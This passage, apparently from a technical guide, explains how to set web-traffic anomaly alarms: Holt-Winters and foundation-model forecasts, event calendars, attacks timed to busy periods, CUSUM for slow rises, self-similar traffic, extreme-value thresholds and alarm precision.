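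Twitter ran the test on the last 14 days of data. According to *Anomaly Detection on Seasonal Metrics via Robust Time Series Decomposition* (2020), STL needs at least seven cycles to estimate a seasonal component accurately. Fourteen days is enough for daily cycles but contains only two weekly ones, so a site whose traffic differs greatly by day of the week needs a longer history. A surge that fills more than half the window also raises the median to surge levels, which makes normal readings look low. Twitter's system emailed a report of the previous day's anomalies, which works for capacity planning but comes too late for someone whose server is failing. Ryan, Parnell and Mahoney (2019), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Advanced Manufacturing*, adapted the approach to update with each new reading, and report that their version outperforms Twitter's software.

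### Updating the forecast with every reading

Holt-Winters smoothing, an older technique, needs very little storage and was designed to run continuously. Brutlag (2000), in *Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring*, added it to RRDtool, an open-source program that stores and graphs measurements. He worked at WebTV, whose service for about a million subscribers produced far more graphs than any technician could watch.

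The forecast is the sum of a level a, a slope b and a seasonal adjustment c, where m is the number of readings in a cycle:

forecast(t+1) = a(t) + b(t) + c(t+1−m)

After each reading the program updates all three:

a(t) = α[y(t) − c(t−m)] + (1 − α)[a(t−1) + b(t−1)]

b(t) = β[a(t) − a(t−1)] + (1 − β)b(t−1)

c(t) = γ[y(t) − a(t)] + (1 − γ)c(t−m)

Each line is a weighted average of what the new reading implies and what the program already held. The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1, and larger ones make the forecast adapt faster. The program also tracks the typical error for each time of day:

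d(t) = γ|y(t) − forecast(t)| + (1 − γ)d(t−m)

The confidence band extends δ·d(t−m) above and below the forecast, with δ usually between 2 and 3. The band is therefore wide at busy times when counts vary a lot, and narrow at night. Because a single reading outside the band is often a false alarm, Brutlag counts these violations over a moving window. By default, the program reports a failure when seven of the last nine readings are violations. With a reading every five minutes, a surge has to last at least half an hour to be reported.

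Brutlag calls the number of violations and the window length probably the hardest settings to choose in advance. They also interact badly with α. He shows that α = 0.28 gives the last 45 minutes 95% of the weight in the level. Suppose the library uses that value and its band is 120 either side of the forecast. At 10:05 its traffic doubles from 600 to 1,200 a minute and stays there. The first reading exceeds the forecast by 600. The level absorbs 28% of the gap each time, so the next four readings exceed it by 432, 311, 224 and 161. The sixth exceeds it by only 116, which is inside the band. The monitor has recorded five of the seven violations it requires, and 1,200 is now within its normal range. With α = 0.1, which Brutlag uses in his own example, the seventh reading would still be 319 above the forecast and the alert would go out.

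A surge also raises the top of the band at the same time the next day, through c and d. If the library's Tuesday surge to 6,000 requests a minute passed through the formulas with α and γ both at 0.1, the top of Wednesday's band at 10:20 would be above 2,000 instead of 720. Brutlag smooths the seasonal values across neighbouring readings, which would spread this bulge over about an hour without removing it. Starting values also fade slowly. With a daily cycle and γ = 0.1, the first day's value still has a weight of 39% after ten days, while the latest reading has 10%. If the monitor is first switched on during an unusual day, that day will affect its forecasts for weeks.

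The usual remedy is to stop the baseline from learning while an alarm is active. Holt-Winters can forecast several steps ahead from its current state. Brutlag mentions this as a way to handle missing data, and the operator can treat readings taken during a surge as missing too. But some rises are permanent, such as when the library merges with a neighbouring one and its traffic doubles. A frozen baseline would then raise alarms indefinitely, so somebody has to decide when it can start learning again.

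Brutlag saw the model as a way to pick out what needs a technician's attention, leaving the judgement to the technician. In *False positives with aberrant behavior detection*, a thread on the RRDtool users' mailing list, someone confused by the results asked whether the feature was useful at all. The reply was that without careful tuning, you can generally remove false alarms only by missing real events.

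### Large pretrained models against simple methods

Technology companies have recently released time-series foundation models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos. These neural networks are trained on huge collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. For a monitor, the natural baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle. With a weekly cycle, its forecast for nine o'clock this Monday is the count from nine o'clock last Monday. Many studies report the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is a forecast's average error divided by the naive forecast's average error on the earlier data, so lower is better.

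The results are mixed, but the pretrained models do well when history is short. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compares six of them with the seasonal naive forecast and three other established methods on 30 datasets, giving the established methods between 2% and 100% of the available training data. On 16 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the established methods at every training size, though on three of those its lead was less than 5% once the other methods had all the data. An established method won with 5% of the data or less on six datasets, and needed at least 20% to win on the other eight. Jerome and Simon recommend using a pretrained model as is for a seasonal series with fewer than 700 past readings. Beyond that rule, they could not predict the winner from features such as length, seasonality or noise, and they advise running a small trial.

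For the hourly road traffic and electricity series, Jerome and Simon's naive forecast used a 24-hour cycle, so it predicted Monday's values from Sunday's. A web operator would use a stronger forecast, the value from the same hour last week, and the comparison gives little evidence of how a pretrained model would do against it.

Another problem with published datasets is that the models may have seen them in training. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite an analysis of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models, of which only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. To avoid this, they generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes and forecast 12 steps ahead with TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. For every combination of process and series length, its average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method. Each classical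 method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one combination. The largest classical failures came when the history contained only two seasonal cycles, too few for the automatic methods to fit a seasonal pattern. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA, a classical method, was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal series of the kind that ARIMA assumes.

On real network traffic, Liu and colleagues found that a small pretrained model from IBM, running on a laptop, matched or beat neural networks trained specifically on the Czech data. They did not compare it with the seasonal naive forecast, which needs less computation. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) included that baseline when forecasting counts of steps in business processes, and the pretrained models beat it, except for some of the smaller, older ones on one dataset. In *Cisco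 Time Series Model Technical Report*, Gou, Khare and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 300 billion data points, over half of them measurements from running computer systems. They report better results than other models on that kind of data, but they were evaluating their own product.

A threshold depends on the forecast's spread as well as its central value. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) measured how often the true value fell outside a band that should contain it 80% of the time. One test used per-second vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction. Ten seconds ahead, the true count fell outside the bands from an earlier version of TimesFM and from another model, Moirai, at almost exactly the expected 20% rate. Half an hour ahead, it fell outside TimesFM's band about 93%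 of the time and Moirai's about 76%. Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed close to 20% throughout. A monitor that forecasts only a few minutes ahead would mostly avoid this failure, but one that sets tomorrow's thresholds tonight might not.

Even a well-calibrated band may be too narrow for alarms. The highest percentile TimesFM-3 provides is the 90th, which one harmless reading in ten should exceed. With a reading every five minutes, an alarm set at that level would go off falsely about 29 times a day. The operator has to estimate higher percentiles some other way, most simply from the model's past errors, and must then choose again between a standard deviation and a MAD.

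A pretrained model probably adds little to the median of past weeks for a site with a year of steady weekly data, but a service that opened three weeks ago has much more to gain from one. The service should check the model's licence, since Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3.

### Known events

Many surges have scheduled causes, so a site can prepare for them. The staff keep a calendar of public holidays, mailshots, launches, broadcasts and their own maintenance, with the expected start and end of each and the pages it should affect. In Brutlag's worked example, traffic on a router link at WebTV went outside its forecast band twice on 31 May 2000, for roughly two hours each time, and at least part of the disturbance followed a scheduled shutdown that the model didn't account for. The calendar also depends on people passing on what they hear, which the FCC's press office failed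 to do before John Oliver's broadcast.

Regression can turn the calendar into a forecast. Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham describe the best-known software for this, Prophet, in *Forecasting at Scale* (2018). It fits the sum

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + error

Here g represents growth, a line whose slope can change at certain points, and s represents the daily, weekly and yearly cycles, built from sine and cosine waves. The last term, h, adds a number κ for each named event on the dates the user lists for it. If the library lists its past Easter closures, Prophet estimates one κ for Easter and applies it to next Easter. Public-health departments fit related regressions to counts of illness.

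With only one past Easter in the data, κ is estimated from a single observation, so anything unusual that happened that day becomes part of the forecast. The user can set Prophet to keep event effects small unless there is strong evidence for larger ones, but it then underestimates real effects. By default, the effect is a fixed number of requests, so if a site has doubled in size since its last sale, the forecast for the next one will be too low unless the user chooses effects that scale with traffic. A long surge that isn't listed as an event can distort the growth trend, but the user can delete it before fitting because Prophet tolerates missing data. The project has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released in 2026, and its developers plan no new features.

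Event information doesn't always improve a forecast. Liu and colleagues gave IBM's model flags for weekends and holidays and saw negligible improvement. The model could already infer weekends from the recent weeks in its input, and 40 weeks of data contain few holidays to learn from. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) reports that Chronos-2, Moirai and a third pretrained model, Toto, struggled in simple tests to use a leading indicator, a second series whose changes come before changes in the series being forecast. A site that supplies its mailing schedule to one of these models should check that the forecast responds to it.

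### Borrowing the size of an event from earlier ones

When an event is new but similar ones have happened, the operator can use their uplift, the factor by which they multiplied normal traffic. If three earlier evening talks at the library multiplied traffic by two, three and six, the average uplift is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 6, or about 3.3, because uplifts combine by multiplication. A standard calculation on the logarithms of the three figures gives an 80% range for the next talk of roughly one to eleven times normal. At a normal 600 requests a minute, that is anything from no visible increase to about 6,600 requests a minute. The library's whole Tuesday surge would fall within this range, whether a crowd or an attack caused it. With only three past events, the staff can get a sensible figure for planning capacity but have almost no ability to recognise an abnormal count.

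Better information about the audience narrows the forecast range more than another statistical method would. The Australian census was nearly a one-off as an online event, yet demand grew as the bureau had modelled because it knew roughly how many households had to respond and when. A library that issues 400 tickets for a talk also knows roughly how many people to expect. Events with an open audience and no precedent are the hardest to forecast, because the forecast amounts to a guess about popularity.

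The same event can also raise traffic by different amounts for different kinds of visitor. Emmons (2025), in *AI Pulse*, reported on AI agents visiting US commerce sites that use Akamai, a company that delivers and protects web traffic. On Black Friday, 28 November, agents sent nearly 4 million requests, and retail sites accounted for most of the spike. Agent traffic on retail sites then fell through the weekend and reached its lowest point of the period on Cyber Monday, another of the year's big online shopping days. Emmons suggests that agents are most useful while prices and stock are changing quickly, and that by Monday most shoppers have decided what to buy. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess from one year's data.

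Four million requests in a day averages only about 46 a second across all the sites. All AI bots, including the crawlers that gather training data, made up 1% to 1.5% of bot traffic on these sites. So in 2025 an agent surge would hardly have changed a retailer's total. It would have mattered to anyone with a separate baseline for agents, because applying the uplift for human shoppers to Cyber Monday would have given them the wrong forecast. Retailers preparing for Black Friday 2026 have only one earlier year of agent traffic to forecast from, and agent use may have grown a great deal since.

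### Unscheduled news

Calendars don't help with unscheduled events like a celebrity's death, so the operator needs signals from outside the site, such as news alerts, trending searches, posts that link to the page, or a colleague who runs a similar site. During the searches for Michael Jackson in 2009, Google could have learned a good deal about its own surge from the simultaneous rise at Yahoo.

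Outside signals often arrive too late for forecasting, as they would have in the sudden rush to Chile's election results. A late signal can still help explain a surge, especially when it names the page people are visiting. A news report about the flood photographs makes a rush to that page much easier to believe, but it would not explain thousands of searches for random words. A matching story also doesn't prove that visitors are genuine, because attackers follow the news too, which was David Bray's argument about the FCC.

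### Attacks timed for an event

Operators commonly raise the alarm threshold for an expected crowd, which can let an attack go undetected. Suppose the library expects 3,000 requests a minute during a talk and raises its threshold from 1,000 to 5,000. An attacker can then add almost 2,000 requests a minute to the expected crowd without setting off the alarm, or almost 4,400 if few people turn up and traffic stays at 600. The library has advertised the time of the talk, so the attacker knows when to try.

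Attackers can use public sports schedules to predict when a site will be busy. SecurityInfoWatch published figures from DataDome, which sells bot protection, about a large European betting platform. On 10 June 2026, the day before the football World Cup opened, the platform received 786,000 requests in 87 seconds, peaking at nearly 18,000 a second. DataDome says it blocked the flood in real time, but it did not name the platform, and the figures describe the success of its own product. The timing fits an attacker who expected a busy site, although one case cannot show intent.

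A long counting interval would have made the flood easier to hide. Averaged over five minutes, 786,000 requests come to about 2,600 a second. Suppose a betting site normally handles 5,000 requests a second and has raised its alarm threshold to 10,000 for the tournament. If the whole flood fell within one five-minute interval, the site's average would be about 7,600 requests a second, too low to trigger the alarm. Counted second by second, traffic would have peaked at about 23,000.

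The library can change its forecast instead of simply loosening the alarm. It can expect 3,000 requests a minute on the talk's page from 18:30 to 20:00 and keep the usual threshold for every other page and hour. It can also set a lower limit, so that it knows to put the threshold back down if the crowd fails to appear. Thresholds can stay the same for counts that should hardly change during an event. DataDome attributed 76.4% of the attack traffic in the wider campaign against the platform to one Russian hosting provider. Few people place bets from rented servers, so the threshold for a separate count of traffic from hosting companies would not have needed raising for the World Cup. A separate count of logins would have been less useful, since 99.79% of the attack traffic went to other parts of the site.

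### Slow rises

A baseline that learns from recent traffic will accept almost any increase that comes slowly enough. The Holt-Winters forecast lags when traffic climbs by a fixed amount at each reading. The lag is about that amount divided by α, and less once the slope term adjusts. If the library uses α = 0.1 and somebody adds ten requests a minute at every five-minute reading, the count settles about 100 above the forecast, inside the band of 120. After 45 hours, traffic has risen from 600 to 6,000 without a violation. Methods based on past weeks take longer to mislead but fail in the same way. Traffic that grows by 4% a week always stays within 20% of the median of the previous eight weeks, and after a year it has grown more than sevenfold.

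DataDome's figures for the same betting platform show a rise of this sort. Blocked requests averaged about 200,000 a day in early June and increased steadily through the month. They totaled nearly 19 million over three weeks, or about 900,000 a day. Legitimate betting presumably grew too as the tournament began, so an operator who saw only the total traffic could easily have attributed the whole increase to football.

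Excluding past alarms from the baseline doesn't help here, because there were no alarms to exclude. One remedy that does work is to add up small errors. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at zero and at each reading becomes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + error(t) − k)

where the error is the count minus the forecast and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Random errors tend to cancel out, but errors that stay on one side accumulate. If the library sets k at 60 and raises an alarm when S passes 500, the slow rise of ten requests per reading triggers it after 30 readings. That is two and a half hours in, with traffic at 900 a minute. *Application of Forecasting Techniques and Control Charts for Traffic Anomaly Detection* applied CUSUM and similar charts to forecast errors in this way, since raw traffic with its daily cycle would set them off every morning. The technique has a limit. A rise of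 five requests per reading would settle at 50 above the forecast, below the allowance, and would never register.

To catch even slower rises, the operator needs a reference that doesn't move. This can be a baseline frozen when somebody checked that traffic was healthy, the same week last year with an allowance for expected growth, or a capacity limit. Twitter's capacity engineers, for example, used load tests to set thresholds above which an anomaly mattered. Real growth will eventually cross any fixed reference, and somebody then has to investigate the cause before approving a new one. It helps to compare traffic with a count that an attacker can't easily inflate. If the library catalogue's traffic has doubled since last October because more people are using it, book loans should have risen too.

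## Setting a threshold when traffic is naturally bursty

After forecasting traffic and its spread, the operator decides how far above the forecast to set the alarm. The usual choice is a fixed number of standard deviations, which often assumes that requests arrive independently, so busy and quiet moments cancel out and a longer average is steadier. If the library's catalogue gets an average of 10 independent requests a second, the count for a single second has a standard deviation of about 3.2, the square root of 10. The average over 100 seconds has a standard deviation one tenth as large. Such arrivals form a Poisson process, a model that telephone engineers used for decades to plan their networks.

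### Traffic that stays bursty

Computer traffic breaks this rule. Leland, Taqqu and colleagues (1994) showed this in *On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic (Extended Version)*, using records from the office networks of Bellcore, a telephone research company in New Jersey. Between August 1989 and February 1992 they logged hundreds of millions of packets, each with a timestamp accurate to a ten-thousandth of a second or better. They analysed four records of 20 to 48 hours each.

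The best-known figure in "On the Self-Similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic" first plots the number of packets in every 100 seconds of one record. Four more plots each zoom in by a factor of ten, until each point covers a hundredth of a second. Apart from a hint of a daily cycle in the first plot, all five look alike, with bursts made up of shorter bursts. Artificial Poisson traffic with a similar average rate turns into an even band of noise once the interval exceeds a few hundred milliseconds. Traffic that stays bursty when averaged over longer and longer intervals is called self-similar.

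The Hurst parameter, H, measures how strongly this happens. If σ² is the variance of the count in one interval, then

variance of the average over m intervals = σ² · m^(2H − 2)

With H = 0.5 the variance falls as 1/m, as it does for independent arrivals. The closer H gets to 1, the less averaging helps. To estimate H, an analyst averages a record over longer and longer blocks and plots the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of m. The slope is 2H − 2. For an ordinary hour in August 1989, Leland and colleagues found a slope of about −0.40, which gives H = 0.80, and two other methods gave 0.79 and 0.82. For packet counts in the ordinary hours of all four records, H was between about 0.85 and 0.95.

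H tended to be higher when the network was busier. In quiet hours it fell to about 0.70 in the two later records. For the small part of that traffic exchanged with the outside world, it was about 0.55, too close to 0.5 to rule out independent arrivals. Leland and colleagues attribute this to machines, which produced most of the traffic at those hours and send more evenly than people do. They also warn that networks at a single company can't represent all office networks.

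### Long transfers and long memory

The usual explanation for self-similar traffic begins with the lengths of individual transfers. Many quantities in computing are heavy-tailed, which means that very large values are far more common than a bell curve allows. In the standard form, the chance that a value U exceeds u falls as a power of u:

P(U > u) ≈ c · u^(−a)

Here c is a constant and a is the tail index. When a lies between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite, so the sample variance tends to keep growing as more data come in. Suppose the library's scanned documents follow this law above one megabyte, with a = 1.3. Then 41% of the files above one megabyte are also above two, 5% are above ten and 0.25% are above 100. An exponential tail that also had 41% above two megabytes would have only 0.03% above ten.

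Leland and colleagues modelled each computer as a source that is either sending at a steady rate or silent, and gave these periods heavy-tailed lengths. If the periods were all fairly short, almost every computer sending now would have stopped within a few minutes, and the current count would be no help in predicting the count an hour later. With heavy tails, a few of the computers sending now are in the middle of very long transfers. The chance that a transfer in progress lasts at least another t seconds falls only as t^(−(a − 1)), and the correlation between counts t seconds apart falls at the same slow rate. This is long-range dependence. Inserting that rate into the variance law gives

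H = (3 − a)/2

so a tail index of 1.3 leads to H = 0.85. As a approaches 2, H approaches 0.5 and averaging works normally again.

In 1994 this was only a plausible model, because Leland and colleagues had not yet analysed the traffic of individual users. Later researchers traced the effect to the sizes of the files people transfer, and early measurements of file sizes roughly agreed with the theory. Fontugne, Abry and colleagues then tested the formula in *Scaling in Internet Traffic* (2017), using a link that connects Japanese universities to the internet. They measured the tail index of flow sizes (the number of packets in each exchange between two computers), and it agreed closely with the H they had measured separately. The same theory predicts that total counts over long intervals follow a bell curve even though the sizes of single transfers don't. A site's counts can therefore follow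 a bell curve while averaging smooths them far less than the independence rule predicts.

Heavy tails aren't the only possible cause of a high H. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) measures H = 0.74 in market data from the futures exchange CME. Shuffling the gaps between packets lowers H to 0.50 without changing the gaps' lengths, so the dependence must come from their order. The same paper simulates events that trigger further events and finds an H of about 0.75 when the process is close to sustaining itself. An operator therefore can't tell from a high H why traffic is bursty.

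### A four-sigma alarm that is really 0.8 sigma

Suppose the library's per-second count averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4, and H is 0.85. To steady the figures, the staff average the counts over 100 seconds. They then set the threshold four standard deviations ("four sigma") above the forecast.

If the staff assume independence, they calculate that the average has a standard deviation of 4/√100 = 0.4, which puts the threshold at 11.6 requests a second. The variance law gives 4 × 100^(0.85 − 1), or 2.0, so averaging halves the standard deviation instead of cutting it tenfold. The threshold is therefore only 0.8 true standard deviations (1.6 requests a second) above the forecast. On a bell curve, ordinary traffic exceeds that about 21% of the time, not the 0.003% the staff expected. Their threshold is equivalent to 696 requests a minute, which is within the library's normal range of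 480 to 720.

The size of the error depends on H:

| H | Standard deviation left after averaging 100 intervals | True height of the "four-sigma" threshold | Share of ordinary readings above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 4.0 standard deviations | 0.003% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 1.6 | 6% |
| 0.85 | 50% | 0.8 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 79% | 0.5 | 31% |

A true four-sigma threshold for the library would be 18 requests a second, or about 1,080 a minute, close to the 1,000 the staff originally chose. Averaging over longer periods doesn't lower it much, because with H = 0.85, cutting the standard deviation tenfold takes about 4.6 million one-second counts, or 54 days of traffic.

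Long-range dependence also makes a baseline less certain than it would be with the same number of independent readings. With H = 0.85, the average of 100 consecutive readings is only about as precise as the average of four independent ones. The estimated spread is also too small, because neighbouring readings tend to be high or low together. An estimate from ten consecutive readings is typically about a quarter too low.

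The simplest remedy is to measure the spread over the same interval the alarm uses. If the alarm uses 100-second averages, the staff can calculate the spread from past 100-second averages, taken from the same hour in many weeks. They then don't have to extrapolate from another interval, so they don't need to know the Hurst parameter H.

### Drift or long memory?

The internet has grown enormously since the Bellcore records, and that growth might smooth out traffic. In *Internet Traffic Tends Toward Poisson and Independent as the Load Increases*, Cao, Cleveland and colleagues found that traffic on uncongested links is bursty and has long-range dependence when few connections are active. As the number of active connections grows, arrivals look more like a Poisson process, and counts vary less relative to their average.

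This seems to contradict the Bellcore finding that busier networks had a higher H, but the two findings are partly about different things. Adding independent sources shrinks the fluctuations relative to the total, while H describes how quickly they shrink as the operator averages over longer periods. The networks also differed in scale. The Bellcore record that included the link to the internet had about 1,200 active computers, whereas the backbone link that Karagiannis, Molle and colleagues studied in *A Nonstationary Poisson View of Internet Traffic* carried between about 8,700 and 19,100 flows a second. A library catalogue with a few hundred readers online is much closer in scale to the Bellcore network.

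On that backbone link, in 2002 and 2003, the gaps between packets followed the distribution a Poisson process predicts. They also passed tests for independence over runs of about 20,000 packets, which is less than a second of traffic. Over several seconds, though, the average rate shifted between short, nearly steady stretches, and an increase was usually followed by a decrease. H was just over 0.6 at shorter intervals and between 0.7 and 0.85 at longer ones, with the change occurring somewhere between 40 and 650 milliseconds, depending on the record.

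Karagiannis and colleagues therefore describe the traffic as a Poisson process whose rate drifts, and they warn that drift is easy to mistake for long-range dependence. They compare it to two insects wandering independently around a garden, which seem to an observer in space to move nearly in step because the earth is carrying both of them. Similarly, two traffic readings an hour apart may look related only because both come from a busy afternoon. When the researchers subtracted a moving average from the traffic, the correlations almost vanished. But the moving average still had an H of about 0.8, so the long memory remained in the drift.

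For an alarm on 100-second averages, this disagreement is mostly about terminology, because averaging doesn't smooth out unpredictable drift under either name. It is more useful to separate drift that the operator can forecast from drift that the operator can't. The daily cycle is the most obvious forecastable drift, and a monitor that hasn't removed it will overestimate H and set its thresholds too high.

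However, removing the cycle doesn't make the remaining fluctuations independent. *Is Forecasting Accuracy Enough?* (2026) subtracts the daily and weekly patterns from a record of Wi-Fi traffic and finds H = 0.84, with a range of 0.78 to 0.90 under other reasonable settings. That estimate uses only fluctuations with periods longer than 16 hours, and the data have a resolution of ten minutes at best, so it doesn't show how traffic behaves within a single morning.

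Fontugne and colleagues studied much shorter periods. They analysed 1,176 daily recordings made between 2001 and 2014, each 15 minutes long, so a daily cycle could have almost no effect within any of them. H was about 0.86 until mid-2006 and about 0.94 after that summer, by which time the network's operators had moved to a link with ten times the capacity. A separate three-day recording from 2013 followed the same law from half a second up to nine hours, a range that includes almost any interval a site's monitor would use. The pattern persisted through more than a decade of growth, but the study covered only one network.

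The researchers also had to deal with attacks in their data, since almost no day was free of significant anomalies. Largely because of these, estimates from whole recordings varied widely from day to day. The researchers therefore divided the traffic into 16 groups by scrambling each packet's source address, and estimated H using the median of the groups, which ignored the few that contained the anomalies. The median is preferred to the mean for a baseline for the same reason, and it has the same limit. When the Sasser worm made up most of the packets on the link, it affected most of the groups, and the method treated the worm as normal.

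H is hard to estimate, even with care. Karagiannis, Molle and Faloutsos conclude in *Long-Range Dependence*, a review of ten years of such research, that analysts have trouble identifying the dependence and estimating its strength unambiguously. An operator can use H to see how badly the independence rule might fail, but shouldn't set a threshold that depends on its second decimal place.

### Fitting the tail instead of assuming a bell curve

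Operators who measure the spread directly are still assuming that ordinary counts follow a bell curve far above the average. Few have enough data to check this, because a threshold that ordinary traffic should cross once in 10,000 readings depends on the part of the distribution where there are almost no observations.

Extreme value theory deals with this problem. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with Dutch dikes. After the North Sea flood of 1953, engineers needed a height that waves would almost never exceed, which might be higher than any wave on record. The theory can be used to extrapolate beyond the record because the extremes of most distributions take one of a small family of shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

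The operator picks a fairly high level t, such as the 98th percentile of past readings, and keeps only the amounts by which readings exceeded it. These excesses roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − t > x, given X > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/s)^(−1/ξ)

The scale s sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly large ones become rare. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, zero an exponential one, and a negative ξ a tail with an upper limit. Software finds the s and ξ that best fit the data. If N of the n readings exceeded t, the threshold z that ordinary readings should cross with probability q is

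z = t + (s/ξ) · [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

Suppose the library has 10,000 one-minute counts from weekday daytimes, about three weeks' worth, and has subtracted the forecast from each. The 98th percentile is 270 requests above the forecast, so 200 counts exceed it, and fitting those excesses gives s = 60 and ξ = 0.2. For q = 1 in 10,000, qn/N is 0.005 and z is about 836 above the forecast. With a forecast of 600, the alarm goes off at 1,436 requests a minute. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 130, roughly the library's, would set the threshold at 1,083 for the same probability. If the fit is right, that lower threshold would raise many more false alarms than the staff intended.

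The threshold is sensitive to the shape ξ. Standard theory gives ξ a standard error of about 0.085 when it is estimated from 200 independent excesses, so a true value of 0.1 or 0.3 wouldn't be surprising. With s kept at 60, those two values give thresholds of about 1,290 and 1,650. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes a tradeoff in choosing t. A very high t leaves too few excesses for a stable fit, while a low one includes ordinary readings that don't belong to the tail.

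Siffer and colleagues turned the method into an algorithm called SPOT, which updates the threshold z as data arrive. After calibrating on about 1,000 readings, SPOT flags any reading above z and leaves it out of the fit. It adds any reading between t and z to the excesses and recalculates z. A reading below t only increases n. A variant called DSPOT first subtracts a moving average of recent normal readings so it can follow a drifting level. The user chooses q and, for DSPOT, the length of the moving average.

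They tested SPOT on two days of traffic from August 2012, from the same Japanese archive that Fontugne and colleagues used. For each 50-millisecond window, they calculated the share of packets that were requests to open a connection, which rises sharply when somebody scans a network for weak points. With q set at 1 in 10,000, the flagged windows contained 86% of the attack flows and less than 4% of the harmless ones. The attack labels came from an automated system that combines several other detectors, so the test partly measures agreement with those detectors. The 4% is also far above q, because a flagged window contains harmless flows as well as attack flows.

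SPOT's first threshold depends on very little data. With 1,000 readings and t at the 98th percentile, there are only 20 excesses to fit. An attack during calibration would distort the fit. So would an attacker who later kept just below z, because those readings join the fit and push the threshold up. Old peaks can also keep the threshold too high. When Siffer and colleagues ran DSPOT on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, its upper threshold stayed too high in the second half of the record because DSPOT had kept peaks from the first half. They suggest keeping only the most recent peaks.

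The method's most serious limitation for traffic is that it assumes independent readings, an assumption the preceding evidence contradicts. Siffer and colleagues left dependent data to future work.

### Why false alarms come in runs

When readings are correlated, those that cross a threshold tend to cluster. This makes waiting for three high readings in a row, a popular remedy for false alarms, less effective.

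Suppose the library's staff have set the threshold correctly, so that 1% of ordinary 100-second readings exceed it. If the readings were independent, three in a row would exceed it one time in a million. But in the standard bell-curve model of self-similar traffic with H = 0.85, neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.62, whether each covers a second or an hour. After one reading exceeds the threshold, the next has about a 20% chance of exceeding it too. Three in a row exceed it about 0.06% of the time, some 600 times as often as if they were independent.

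The rule still helps, since 0.06% is much less than 1%. But it delays every true alarm by another 200 seconds, and staff who trusted the one-in-a-million figure would get far more false alarms than they expected. Brutlag's default of seven violations in nine readings has the same weakness.

Clustering also affects extreme-value thresholds. If the library's 200 excesses came in groups of four, they represent only about 50 separate episodes, and the standard error of the shape parameter doubles to about 0.17. The chosen probability still describes the long-run share of readings above the threshold, but the alarms arrive unevenly. If one reading in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the person on duty might get four texts in one morning and then none for about three months. The staff can treat each cluster as one event, send one text, and use only the cluster's highest reading in the fit. The probability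 then refers to episodes, which is closer to what the person on duty cares about.

### Bursts shorter than the counting interval

Long counting intervals hide short surges, and even a minute can be too long. Suppose 300 extra requests reach the library's server within one second. The load for that second is 31 times normal, and the server may start dropping requests, but the minute's count rises only from 600 to 900, below the threshold of 1,000.

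In two weeks of Bellcore's external traffic from October 1989, Leland and colleagues found that the rate in the busiest five seconds was about 150 times the average, and in the busiest five milliseconds about 710 times. A claim that traffic "peaked at ten times normal" therefore means little without the length of the interval measured.

Some harmful bursts are far too short for ordinary monitoring. Microbursts typically last tens to hundreds of microseconds, according to Ihle, Zink and Menth (2026), in *High-Speed Generation of Periodic Traffic Patterns on P4TG*, while common network monitoring tools take readings seconds apart. A burst that fills a link for 200 microseconds uses 0.02% of the link's capacity for that second, and 100 such bursts in a second use only 2%. Using a purpose-built traffic generator, Ihle and colleagues showed that such bursts could overload a receiving computer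 or a network switch while being very hard to detect from the average traffic rate. Counting dropped packets can reveal bursts that measuring average traffic does not.

Attackers also send longer pulses. Ihle and colleagues cite measurements at an internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, in which pulsed attacks made up 27% of all denial-of-service attacks. The pulses lasted about a minute, so a site that counted traffic only in five-minute blocks could miss them.

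Shortening the interval can make an alarm miss smaller sustained increases, because short counts vary more and need a higher threshold. With the library's figures, a four-sigma threshold is 26 requests a second for one-second counts and 18 for 100-second averages. The one-second alarm would catch the burst of 300 but miss a steady rise to 20 requests a second, double the normal load, which the 100-second alarm would catch. Small counts also fit a bell curve poorly, so fitting the tail matters more for the one-second threshold.

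A site that counts traffic over both short and long intervals needs a separate threshold for each, based on the spread of counts measured at that interval. An alarm that checks every second makes 86,400 checks a day, and each one can raise a false alarm.

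## Working out how many alarms will be true

The threshold determines how often harmless traffic raises an alarm. To predict what share of the alarms will be true, the operator also needs the base rate. Suppose a share π of all cases is pathological, and the monitor has detection rate d and false alarm rate f. True alarms then make up πd of all cases and false alarms (1 − π)f, so

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

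This is Bayes' theorem, and it is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that an alarm is true = π/(1 − π) × d/f

The odds that an alarm is true are the odds before the alarm multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. Of the 200 hours that the library's staff reviewed, 40 were pathological and 160 were not, so the odds began at 1 to 4. An alarm multiplied them by 90%/5%, or 18, which gives 18 to 4, the 82% precision in the earlier table. But if only one hour in 1,000 of live traffic is pathological, the odds begin at 1 to 999 and an alarm raises them to 18 to 999, so the same monitor has a precision of less than 2%.

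### Axelsson's two intrusions a day

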